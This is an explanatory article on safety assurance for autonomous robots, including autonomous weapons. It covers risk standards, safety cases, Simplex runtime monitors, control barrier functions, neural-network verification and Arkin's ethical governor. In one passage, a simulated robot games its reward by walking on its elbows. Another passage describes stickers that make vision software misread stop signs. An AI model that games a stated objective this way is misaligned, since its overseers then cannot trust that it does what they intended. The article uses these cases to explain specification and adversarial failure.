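# Safety assurance for autonomous robots in armed conflict and civilian use

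## What it means to assure the safety of an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person choosing each action. Such robots now drive cars, move goods around factories and inspect nuclear sites. Others are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and railway signals, but confidence in an autonomous robot is harder to justify because its actions depend partly on what it encounters.

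A safe delivery robot does not knock people over or roll into traffic, and it stops if its camera fails. A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles until its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. Because it is meant to destroy its target, its safety cannot mean that it harms nobody. It might mean that the munition does not explode in its launcher, that it strikes only military vehicles, or that it spares an ambulance driving behind one. These are separate requirements, and evidence that the munition meets one does little to show that it meets the others.

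### The basic terms

The US military's definitions are a convenient start because they cover weapons as well as ordinary equipment. *System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. A worn brake on the delivery robot is a hazard. The unplanned event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, is called a mishap.

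Risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how probable it is. A robot that bruises someone's ankle every week poses a different risk from one that kills someone once in twenty years, and the standard ranks such risks in a matrix. A death that is unlikely but possible during the life of one item ranks as "Serious", and one so improbable that nobody expects to see it still ranks as "Medium". A hazard comes off the scale only if it is removed altogether, and training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as removal. The standard is still in use. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to the Department of the Air Force's safety rules, refers to the same risk levels.

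MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No moving robot meets that definition, let alone an armed one. In its overview of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protective systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission defines safety less strictly, as freedom from unacceptable risk (IEC, 2022). In practice the Department of Defense also works with the less strict definition, since it describes system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost.

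Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working when needed. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a thermal sensor in a motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats. On the delivery robot, a bumper switch that stops the wheels provides functional safety. A layer of foam on the robot's front also protects people, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't sense or respond to anything.

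An integrity level specifies how rarely a protective function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 defines four levels. In the IEC's example, a function that reduces expected deaths from one in 10 years to one in about 800 years is assigned the lowest. Integrity levels apply to functions, such as the bumper stop, and not to the robot as a whole, so a high level for the stop is no evidence that the robot will choose a sensible route.

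A safe state is a condition the robot can enter when something goes wrong. For the delivery robot, this is usually standing still with the brakes on, but stopping on a level crossing would not be safe.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the machine to work, including the place, the weather, the speed and the people present. For the delivery robot, it might be the pavements of one town, in daylight, without snow. A rough counterpart for weapons is the set of constraints on task, targets, environment, and time and area of operation that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019).

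*Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, describes assurance as giving people "justified confidence" that a machine will work safely and dependably, even as it gains more autonomy. An operator might be confident in a delivery robot because nothing went wrong last month, but testing its brakes on wet leaves and having an outside engineer check the results would give that confidence some justification.

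Engineers usually set out that justification in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. British defence projects use safety cases for military equipment, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the official definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case for the delivery robot might claim that it will not seriously injure pedestrians in the town centre, split that claim by hazard (collision, tipping over, battery fire) and attach test results and incident logs to each part. That case would not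 cover the robot if the company moved it to a hillier town.

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability is how well one can say what the system will do in a particular circumstance. People often confuse the two, and the ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to show the difference. A well-made mine is highly reliable because it always detonates when something above a certain weight presses on it. Its mechanism is also well understood, but its effects are unpredictable because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. In most places where armies used these mines, they harmed civilians indiscriminately, and a 1997 treaty banned them.

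The mine also illustrates the ICRC's distinction between two kinds of predictability. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowing the process by which a machine works, and predictability in the broad sense is knowing the outcome of switching it on. A loitering munition that homes on radar is, like the mine, predictable only in the narrow sense. It may detect the right radar signature every time and attack nothing else, but the person who launches it cannot say which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

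The same is true of civilian robots. Suppose the delivery robot always halts when an object comes within half a metre. On a quiet street, it pauses briefly. Outside a stadium after a match, it may be stuck for an hour, and at a kerb it may stop with its back wheels in a cycle lane. The machine and its rule are the same in all three places, so predictability depends on more than the design. According to the ICRC, it also depends on the environment, the machine's interaction with that environment and the complexity of the task. Engineers can vouch for an aircraft autopilot more easily than for a self-driving car partly because airspace is a simpler environment than a city street. For the same reason, restricting a robot to a narrower operational design domain can make it more predictable without any change to its software.

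Learned controllers, which are control or perception software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, also take away some knowledge of the process. The ICRC compares one kind of training, in which software learns by trial and error to pursue a goal, to a drop of water landing on an unmapped mountain. One can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or what will happen on the way. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that poor or biased data can cause unpredictable results in military systems, including possible violations of international law.

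Test results apply most directly to the conditions of the test, and understanding how a system works provides much of the justification for extending them to new conditions. There is still a reasonable case that good outcomes are enough, since people rely on sniffer dogs that pass tests without knowing how a dog's nose works. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) calls for both: a military AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. Lawyers have not settled the question either. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) opens its list of questions by asking whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning able to distinguish military targets from civilians as the law of war requires.

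### Three things "guarantee" can mean

A manufacturer who guarantees that a robot is safe may be offering a proof, a statistical bound or a judgement about acceptable risk. Each needs different evidence and fails in different ways.

A proof shows that a property holds in every case that satisfies certain assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$. Its stopping distance is

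$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance $d$ is about 0.86 metres. Under these assumptions, if the sensors detect every stationary person at least one metre ahead, the robot is certain never to hit one. On wet leaves, braking might drop to 0.5 metres per second squared, which would increase the stopping distance to 2.55 metres. The theorem would still be true, but its braking assumption would no longer hold for the robot on the pavement.

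The property being proved can be wrong, as can the assumptions. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which fully met the stated goal. Specification errors are also common in ordinary engineering. In a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, summarised by the IEC, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases. A proof that the software met its specification would not have caught those errors.

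A statistical bound is a claim about frequency, for example that the robot has fewer than one collision per 10,000 kilometres, with 95% confidence. Roughly 30,000 kilometres without a collision would support that claim, if the collision rate is constant and future driving resembles past driving. The bound does not rule out a collision tomorrow. The ICRC's experts doubted that testers can know what share of a robot's possible behaviour they have covered, so that any assessment of performance is an estimate. A bound also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Devitt and colleagues point out that frequent updates undermine the traditional practice of certifying a machine once, before sale. When image-recognition software labels an object "94% pedestrian", that number is an output for one image, not a bound on the error rate. Estimating the error rate requires comparing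 many such scores with what was really there.

Someone must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No measurement can settle this, because the answer depends on who is judging and what they get in return. The IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The UK Ministry of Defence wants risks to be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012) defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk, while Serious and High risks require more senior officials and the agreement of a user representative. The standard requires engineers to consider harm to the public when they look for hazards, but it gives the public no comparable say in accepting the risk.

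The judgement can also become outdated. Rodriguez explains that the Department of Defense dropped the notion of "residual" risk partly because it let programmes close a hazard and stop looking for improvements. Current practice requires someone to accept a known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and to accept it again if experience shows that the risk has changed.

A claim that a robot is safe can mean that part of its behavior has been proven correct, that its accident rate has been measured, or that the people exposed to it accept the risk. None of these establishes the others. A company can prove that its robot brakes correctly without knowing how often the camera misses a child, and a town's residents can refuse to live with a fleet's accident rate even when it is well measured. Most disputes over whether a robot's safety can be guaranteed become clearer once the parties say which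 of these claims they mean.

### What armed conflict changes

Some of the harm in war is intended. MIL-STD-882E accounts for this by defining a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, though it also includes environmental harm from planned events. A munition that destroys the tank its operators were targeting has therefore caused no mishap. Hitting an ambulance that they did not mean to attack is an unintended engagement and, on a plain reading of the definition, also a mishap. Autonomy makes it hard to separate intended from unintended harm, because the user of an autonomous weapon intends to attack a category, such as radars of a certain type, without knowing the specific target, time or place. If the weapon hits such a radar beside a clinic, it has worked as designed, and whether the operators intended the consequences is more a question for the law than for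 safety engineering. The ICRC argues that commanders who cannot foresee such effects will struggle to meet their legal obligations, and doubts that autonomous weapons could be lawful outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

An adversary also alters the environment on purpose. Researchers have made the image recognition used in self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting small stickers on the sign. Most people on city streets are not trying to fool the cars, so a failure rate measured there helps predict how often the cars will fail in ordinary use. An enemy searches for an input that causes a failure and then repeats it. Even if a recogniser errs on only one image in a million, it can fail often once the enemy finds that image and paints it on its lorries. An enemy can also defeat a safety proof by breaking its assumptions, for example by jamming the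 satellite navigation that the proof assumes is working.

Communications fail, often because of jamming. This weakens human-on-the-loop supervision, in which a person watches an autonomous system and can intervene or switch it off. According to the ICRC, the supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening, which for a remote machine is a permanent communication link. Devitt and colleagues suggest automated checks that continually query a robot to confirm that it is following its rules, but they exclude contested and communications-denied environments.

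Stopping is sometimes unsafe even for civilian machines. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a busy motorway endangers those behind it. A loitering munition normally has no safe way to stop. It can fly on until its fuel runs out, return towards its own side, or dive into ground that looks empty, but each option leaves an explosive charge where it may harm someone. A supply vehicle that stops under fire is doing what its civilian designers would have chosen, but in about the worst place to do it.

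Much civilian robot safety has relied on keeping people away from robots, with fences around factory arms and nets around test drones. Armed forces have used a version of the same method. Most of the autonomous weapons the ICRC surveyed in 2019 defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles. The great majority were not mobile, and almost all had a human supervisor. A munition searching for targets over a road has no fence around it, and its operators do not control who drives there. The differences between military and civilian robots are matters of degree, since delivery robots also lose their signal and people will try to confuse them. But a civilian operator whose safety case no longer holds can usually withdraw the robot until the problem is fixed, while a commander may have to weigh withdrawing it against the danger of going without it.

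### What each kind of evidence can show

The UK Ministry of Defence allows a safety case to draw on factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. The evidence about autonomous robots is similarly mixed, and one kind cannot substitute for another.

Mathematical proof covers every case within a model, including cases nobody thought to test, but it cannot show that the model matches the actual robot or its surroundings. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by changing one feature of a scene and watching the robot's response, although they sample a small set of conditions. Simulation covers more conditions, but it may itself be wrong. According to the ICRC, simulations generally cannot replicate the real world even for simple tasks.

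Records of how deployed machines have behaved include events that designers left out of their models. They provide little evidence about rare events or new machines, and they depend on someone reporting what happened. In war, the people who know most may have reasons not to report it, and it can be hard to establish afterwards whether a machine or a person chose the target.

Standards and rules show what an organisation is required to do, but not whether anyone complied or whether compliance reduced harm. Expert reviews can address questions that nobody has yet measured, and they are good at finding hazards, but agreement among experts is no substitute for a failure rate. The ICRC's report is evidence of this second kind. It draws on a two-day meeting with fourteen outside specialists in June 2018 and on further research. Its conclusions are those of an organisation that wants states to limit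 autonomy in weapons, and the specialists do not necessarily share them. The report's distinction between reliability and predictability holds as a matter of logic, but its forecasts about what learned software can and cannot do need checking against later experiments.

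## Control architectures and formal proofs

A modern robot's software is usually too complex to prove safe as a whole, particularly when part of it has learned from data, so engineers try to verify smaller parts. Most often, they leave the main controller unverified, add a simple component that can overrule it, and prove that this component keeps the robot within safe limits. Other researchers try to verify the program that makes the robot's decisions or the neural network that interprets its sensor readings. A few have designed components that would stop an armed robot from firing unlawfully.

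### Run-time assurance and the Simplex design

Run-time assurance is a design in which a simple trusted monitor overrides a complex untrusted controller before the machine crosses a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with a near-crash in May 2016. A student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but it could equally be a neural network or a language model that plans a robot's movements.

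The best-known version of the design is Simplex, which was about twenty years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to modular control systems. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate". A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the resulting state. If that state is safe, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch transfers control to a trusted backup controller, which takes a simple action such as braking. This cycle repeats many times a second.

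In symbols, let $x$ be the robot's current state, including its position and speed, and let $u_{\text{des}}$ be the command that the untrusted controller wants. Let $F$ be the model that predicts the next state, $u_b$ the backup command and $C$ the set of safe states. The command that reaches the motors is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

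Engineers choose the set of states $C$ so that the backup controller always keeps the robot in $C$ if it starts there. To prove safety, suppose the robot starts in $C$. If the switch accepts a command, the robot stays in $C$ because the monitor has checked that the next state is in $C$. If the switch rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the robot in $C$. The robot therefore never leaves $C$, whatever commands the untrusted controller sends.

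This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so a company can replace the neural network without redoing the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

The difficult part is finding $C$. It has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet, since a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed but will. Engineers can calculate $C$ in advance, but this becomes very hard for complex machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. Auto GCAS does this by projecting its recovery manoeuvre over a digital map of the terrain. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time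 Identification* (2026) explains that guarantees calculated in advance depend on the accuracy of the underlying calculations, and become overly conservative when those calculations are restrictive.

The backup controller also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A ground robot can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but only until it runs out of fuel. A loitering munition can also circle, but it normally has no safe way to end its flight, so engineers would struggle to specify a backup that is safe for more than a few hours.

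Engineers must also decide how early the switch should act, because the machine crashes if it acts too late and people stop using it if it acts too early. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

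ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, standardizes run-time assurance for aircraft and is intended chiefly for drones. It describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These components must meet the level of assurance that a separate safety assessment requires, but the complex function they supervise need not. A manufacturer could therefore use a component from the car industry, or software whose source code is unavailable. ASTM expects the standard to help regulators accept automation that has been difficult to certify by traditional methods. But F3269 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and following it does not amount to a proof. Each manufacturer must still determine the safe boundaries for its own aircraft and show that they are correct.

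### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system can switch abruptly between its two controllers, and it may jump back and forth between them. Jumping back and forth wears out motors, and a car that intervened only by braking hard would be unpleasant to ride in. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention.

The idea is to summarise the robot's safety in a single number, $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The safe set is then

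$$C = \{x : h(x) \geq 0\}.$$

The robot stays in this set if every command satisfies the condition

$$\dot h(x) \geq -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the robot is far from the edge, $h$ is large and the robot may approach the edge quickly. As $h$ shrinks, the robot must approach more slowly, and on the edge itself $h$ may not fall at all. The condition implies that $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never drops below zero if $h$ starts at or above zero. The function $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if the robot always has some available command that satisfies the condition.

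A filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller issued. If the original command is already permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Consider a warehouse robot heading straight for a shelf. It is $d$ metres away, moves at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $a$. The distance $d$ alone will not serve as $h$, because its rate of change is simply $-v$, which the command does not affect directly. Subtracting the braking distance solves this:

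$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the robot accelerates at $u$, with negative values meaning braking, then $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the condition becomes

$$u \leq a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The limits below are for a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and $\alpha = 1$ per second.

| Distance to shelf | Value of $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
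|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the main controller commands a constant speed, the filter changes nothing at five metres, applies half braking at two metres and full braking at one metre. A Simplex switch with the same safe set would change nothing until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible.

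The guarantee fails if no command satisfies all the constraints at once. Suppose the robot must brake hard to avoid the shelf, but a second constraint forbids hard braking because a forklift is close behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between safety constraints and the limits of a machine's motors. It gives tests that engineers can run in advance to show that a solution will exist throughout a region, but most of its results apply to linear systems, whose equations of motion are much simpler than those of most robots.

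A safety filter may also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. A robot that stops permanently behind a pillar, for example, has not violated any safety constraint. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that come to rest in the wrong place, drift away indefinitely or repeat the same loop.

### A valid proof on a slippery floor

The robot in the table reacts instantly, which no real robot does. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to respond. At 2 metres per second, the stopping-distance formula used earlier for the delivery robot gives 0.4 metres for the delay and 1 metre for braking, or 1.4 metres in all. An engineer can therefore prove that a robot moving at this speed will stop without hitting the shelf if the delay is at most 0.2 seconds, the braking is at least 2 metres per second squared, and the sensors detect the shelf from at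 least 1.4 metres away.

Someone then spills oil on the floor, which halves the robot's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. The braking distance doubles to 2 metres, so the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop. If it still begins its stop at 1.4 metres, it covers 0.4 metres at full speed and brakes over the remaining metre. It hits the shelf at $\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 1}$, or about 1.4 metres per second, about 70% of its original speed.

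The sensors detected the shelf on time, and the delay was what the engineer said it would be. Only the assumption about braking was false, so the theorem is still valid but no longer applies, as with the delivery robot on wet leaves. The monitor cannot detect this unless it measures the grip. When the robot is two metres from the shelf, the monitor calculates a margin of 0.6 metres, although a collision is already unavoidable.

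One remedy is to prove the theorem for the worst floor the robot might meet. If the engineer assumes braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the robot will start its stop at 2.4 metres and remain safe on oil. If its sensors are reliable only to 1.4 metres, it must instead slow to about 1.5 metres per second, even on dry floors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, in which the model includes a disturbance of unknown but limited size and the proof covers every disturbance within that limit. Another option is to accept a somewhat weaker guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set. Both approaches still require measurement and statistical testing to establish how slippery the floors get.

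### Safe-ROS and the checking of decisions

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied the idea of a small, verified safety component to a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot was a Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled model, and its software was built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs. The ordinary navigation software located the robot on a map and planned its route, while a separate safety program could stop it. The researchers gave the safety program a single requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

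The safety program is an agent, meaning a program that makes decisions from plans and explicit "beliefs", which are entries in a database. When the laser scanner measures a distance below 5 centimetres, the surrounding software adds the belief "too close". The agent's only plan is to respond to that belief by sending a stop signal and then adding the belief "stopped". Another small program, the interceptor, normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero when it receives a stop signal.

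The researchers verified the agent by model checking, in which a tool checks a property on every path a program can take, whereas ordinary testing covers only the paths someone chooses to try. They showed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. For the interceptor, they wrote a simplified model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the model outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

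These proofs establish less than is required. The model checker could not express explicit timing, so the verified property has only "eventually" where the requirement has "immediately". The property also concerns the agent's beliefs, not the motion of the wheels. The agent adds the belief "stopped" after sending its signal, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, not the Python program that ran on the robot.

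Benjumea and colleagues report that they also did not verify the laser scanner's processing, the ROS communication software or the operating system. They wanted the navigation and safety systems to be independent, but in the prototype both used the same computer and scanner, so one fault could disable both. They also point out that stopping near something hazardous may not be safe.

With the warehouse robot's braking and delay on a dry floor, a robot that begins to stop 5 centimetres from an obstacle avoids a collision only if it is moving at 0.2 metres per second or less. The Scout Mini may brake better, but the proof does not include speed or braking distance. It therefore shows that the program reacts at the 5-centimetre threshold, but not that this distance is enough to avoid a collision.

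The team did test the complete system. In a simulated nuclear store, the safety program intervened repeatedly, even after the researchers had adjusted the navigation software to avoid risky routes. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. These tests are useful evidence that the parts worked together, and they concern what the proofs omitted. But the researchers tested only a few situations, which they chose themselves.

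Model checking suits programs of this kind because they are small. An agent with 20 yes-or-no inputs faces about a million combinations at each decision, and about a trillion over two successive decisions. Researchers have also used the same tool on agents that make decisions for autonomous vehicles and on vehicles driving in convoy. However, the tool does not handle probabilities, and Benjumea and colleagues say that modelling image processing or route planning in an agent language would not be effective. Robots increasingly use neural networks for those tasks.

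### Verifying neural networks

To verify a neural network, researchers specify a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for all of them. For a network that recognises road signs, the inputs might be every image that differs from a particular photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the property might be that the output is always "stop sign". There are far too many images to test individually, so the verifier has to analyse them all together.

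Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

The largest possible output is 1, because only one of the two terms can be positive at a time. A fast verifier might calculate the range of each term separately and add the two maximums of 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for $y$. It would then fail to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A more thorough verifier would treat positive and negative values of $x$ as separate cases and find the correct maximum. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. Fifty units can produce more than a thousand trillion cases, and vision networks have far more than fifty.

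This growth limits complete verifiers, which always reach the right answer if they run for long enough. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks, any complete verifier must take exponentially long in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers are faster and can handle larger networks by using approximations like the one above, but they sometimes fail to prove things that are true. The same paper warns against calling a network robust just because attacks with many altered images have failed, since other altered images might still succeed.

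Better algorithms avoid many of the cases in practice, and researchers compare them at an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Researchers are also trying to use more computing power. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods that engineers developed to split the training of very large models across processors.

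Because computers round numbers, a proof about a network as a mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs on the robot. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) evaluated tools that check the program itself, including its rounding. The tools did best on individual components, such as a single layer. On problems containing whole networks, they solved less than 10%, and many stopped returning useful output. Verifiers can also have bugs. The references in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include work on detecting unsound verifiers, which can report a property as proven when it is false.

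Even a perfect verifier would need someone to state the right property. Defining all images within 1% of a given photograph is easy, but nobody has a mathematical definition of all images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can use a verifier to prove that a network detects every pedestrian. For vision, researchers can mostly state properties about small changes to known images, whereas a robot's most dangerous errors may involve scenes unlike any in its data. Verification is more promising for networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed, because engineers can describe the unsafe situations directly.

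### An ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied a similar architecture to weapons. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. In UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, he explains that the governor contains prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from a human commander. It permits an attack only if the attack violates no prohibition and a commander's obligation requires it. Otherwise it blocks the weapon from firing. In Simplex terms, the targeting software is the untrusted controller and holding fire is the backup.

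Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and ran it on a simulated drone. Each prohibition was a logical formula, including one that forbade attacks on identified targets near cultural landmarks. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The targeting software proposed to fire, but the governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported which rule had applied.

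In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, so the prototype searched for a combination of weapon and release point that would destroy the convoy with the least harm to civilians. It found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The prototype allowed the strike because of the military importance it had assigned to the convoy. The weapon data and the table used to weigh military importance against civilian harm were hypothetical.

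*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate component for human responsibility, a prototype "responsibility advisor" that advises the operator of an autonomous system capable of lethal force before a mission. The paper also discusses what should follow if an operator overrides the system. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards, in the hope of discouraging illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use the design.

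The main objection is that the governor assumes the hardest part of the problem has been solved. Its rules refer to facts, such as "the target is a combatant", that other software must supply. A map can show where a cemetery is, but not whether a man at the graveside is a soldier, a mourner or both, or whether a wounded fighter is trying to surrender. Arkin has acknowledged that the design assumes robots will be able to identify targets accurately.

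In a hypothetical market with 990 civilians and 10 fighters, a recogniser that classifies 95% of each group correctly would label about 59 people as fighters, of whom about 50 would be civilians. If the governor accepts those labels, it can apply every rule correctly and still permit fire at civilians. The design allows the robot to attack only when its certainty reaches a threshold, and a stricter threshold would reduce these errors. But the certainty score comes from the same perception software, and the governor has no independent way to check it.

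Arkin replies that robots should be compared with soldiers, who also make mistakes, and that robots may eventually do better. He argues in UNODA that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a soldier might shoot out of fear. It feels no anger, and it may have better sensors and combine information from more sources. It can also avoid the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

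The argument about self-protection is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require robots to recognise people better than soldiers do. If commanders accept losing the robot or letting the target escape, the robot can wait until the situation is clearer, though a munition already diving has little time to wait. The other points describe what future robots might achieve and do not show that any robot can identify civilians reliably. Arkin wrote in 2017 that such ethical technology was probably "a decade or two away" from possible use in battle. His comparison is a reasonable standard for judging such a robot, but showing that a robot meets it would require evidence of actual performance, which the governor's logic cannot provide.

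### Robots that simulate consequences

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, has tried a method that depends less on written rules. Each of his robots has a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs as the robot moves. According to his post on Robohub, a robotics website, the robot generates several possible next actions and simulates each one to evaluate what would happen. It then blocks the unsafe actions, and its ordinary controller chooses from the rest. For ethical behaviour, the robot also predicts what would happen to others, and it can favour an action that protects them.

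Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the idea with real robots in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014). One robot, A, had the consequence engine, and a second, H, stood in for a human heading towards a hole. A sometimes put itself at risk to keep H from harm. In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) notes that A appeared to follow two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans and, when its other duties allow, itself. He called A a "minimally ethical robot" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

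The researchers then added a second robot in the role of a human, so that A might have to choose which one to save. They ran the experiment many times, and according to Elektor, an electronics magazine, A saved one in some runs and the other in others. Winfield also shows a run in which A dithered and saved neither. The two robots were in equal danger, and the engine had no rule for choosing between equally good rescues. The experiment revealed the need for such a rule, and a designer could add one, for instance that the robot should commit to its first choice.

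Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) contrast their work on physical robots with earlier research, including Arkin's, that was mostly theoretical or confined to simulation. Physical robots provide stronger evidence because their wheels can slip and they have limited time to act. But the tests with a hole posed a much simpler problem than a battlefield does. The "humans" were robots, so robot A never had to work out who was a person, and the only harm was falling into the hole.

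The approaches also require different things from their designers. Arkin's governor needs rules precise enough for a computer, and he notes that ethical principles are usually abstract and often conflict. Winfield's engine needs a simulator that predicts the world well enough, and a way to score the results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that an ethics of consequences is easier to build because a robot can estimate consequences in simulation. That is true of a collision within the next few seconds, but the effects of destroying a bridge are much harder to simulate a month ahead, and a robot might do better to follow a rule against destroying it.

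How a robot scores predicted outcomes matters as much as how well it predicts them. In a later experiment, a robotic assistant predicted which of several buttons a person was about to choose and waved its arms if she was heading for the wrong one. Its builders also made a competitive version. A robot that can foresee harm can also use that ability to cause it, so accurate prediction does not show that a robot will act well.

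### Errors outside the proof

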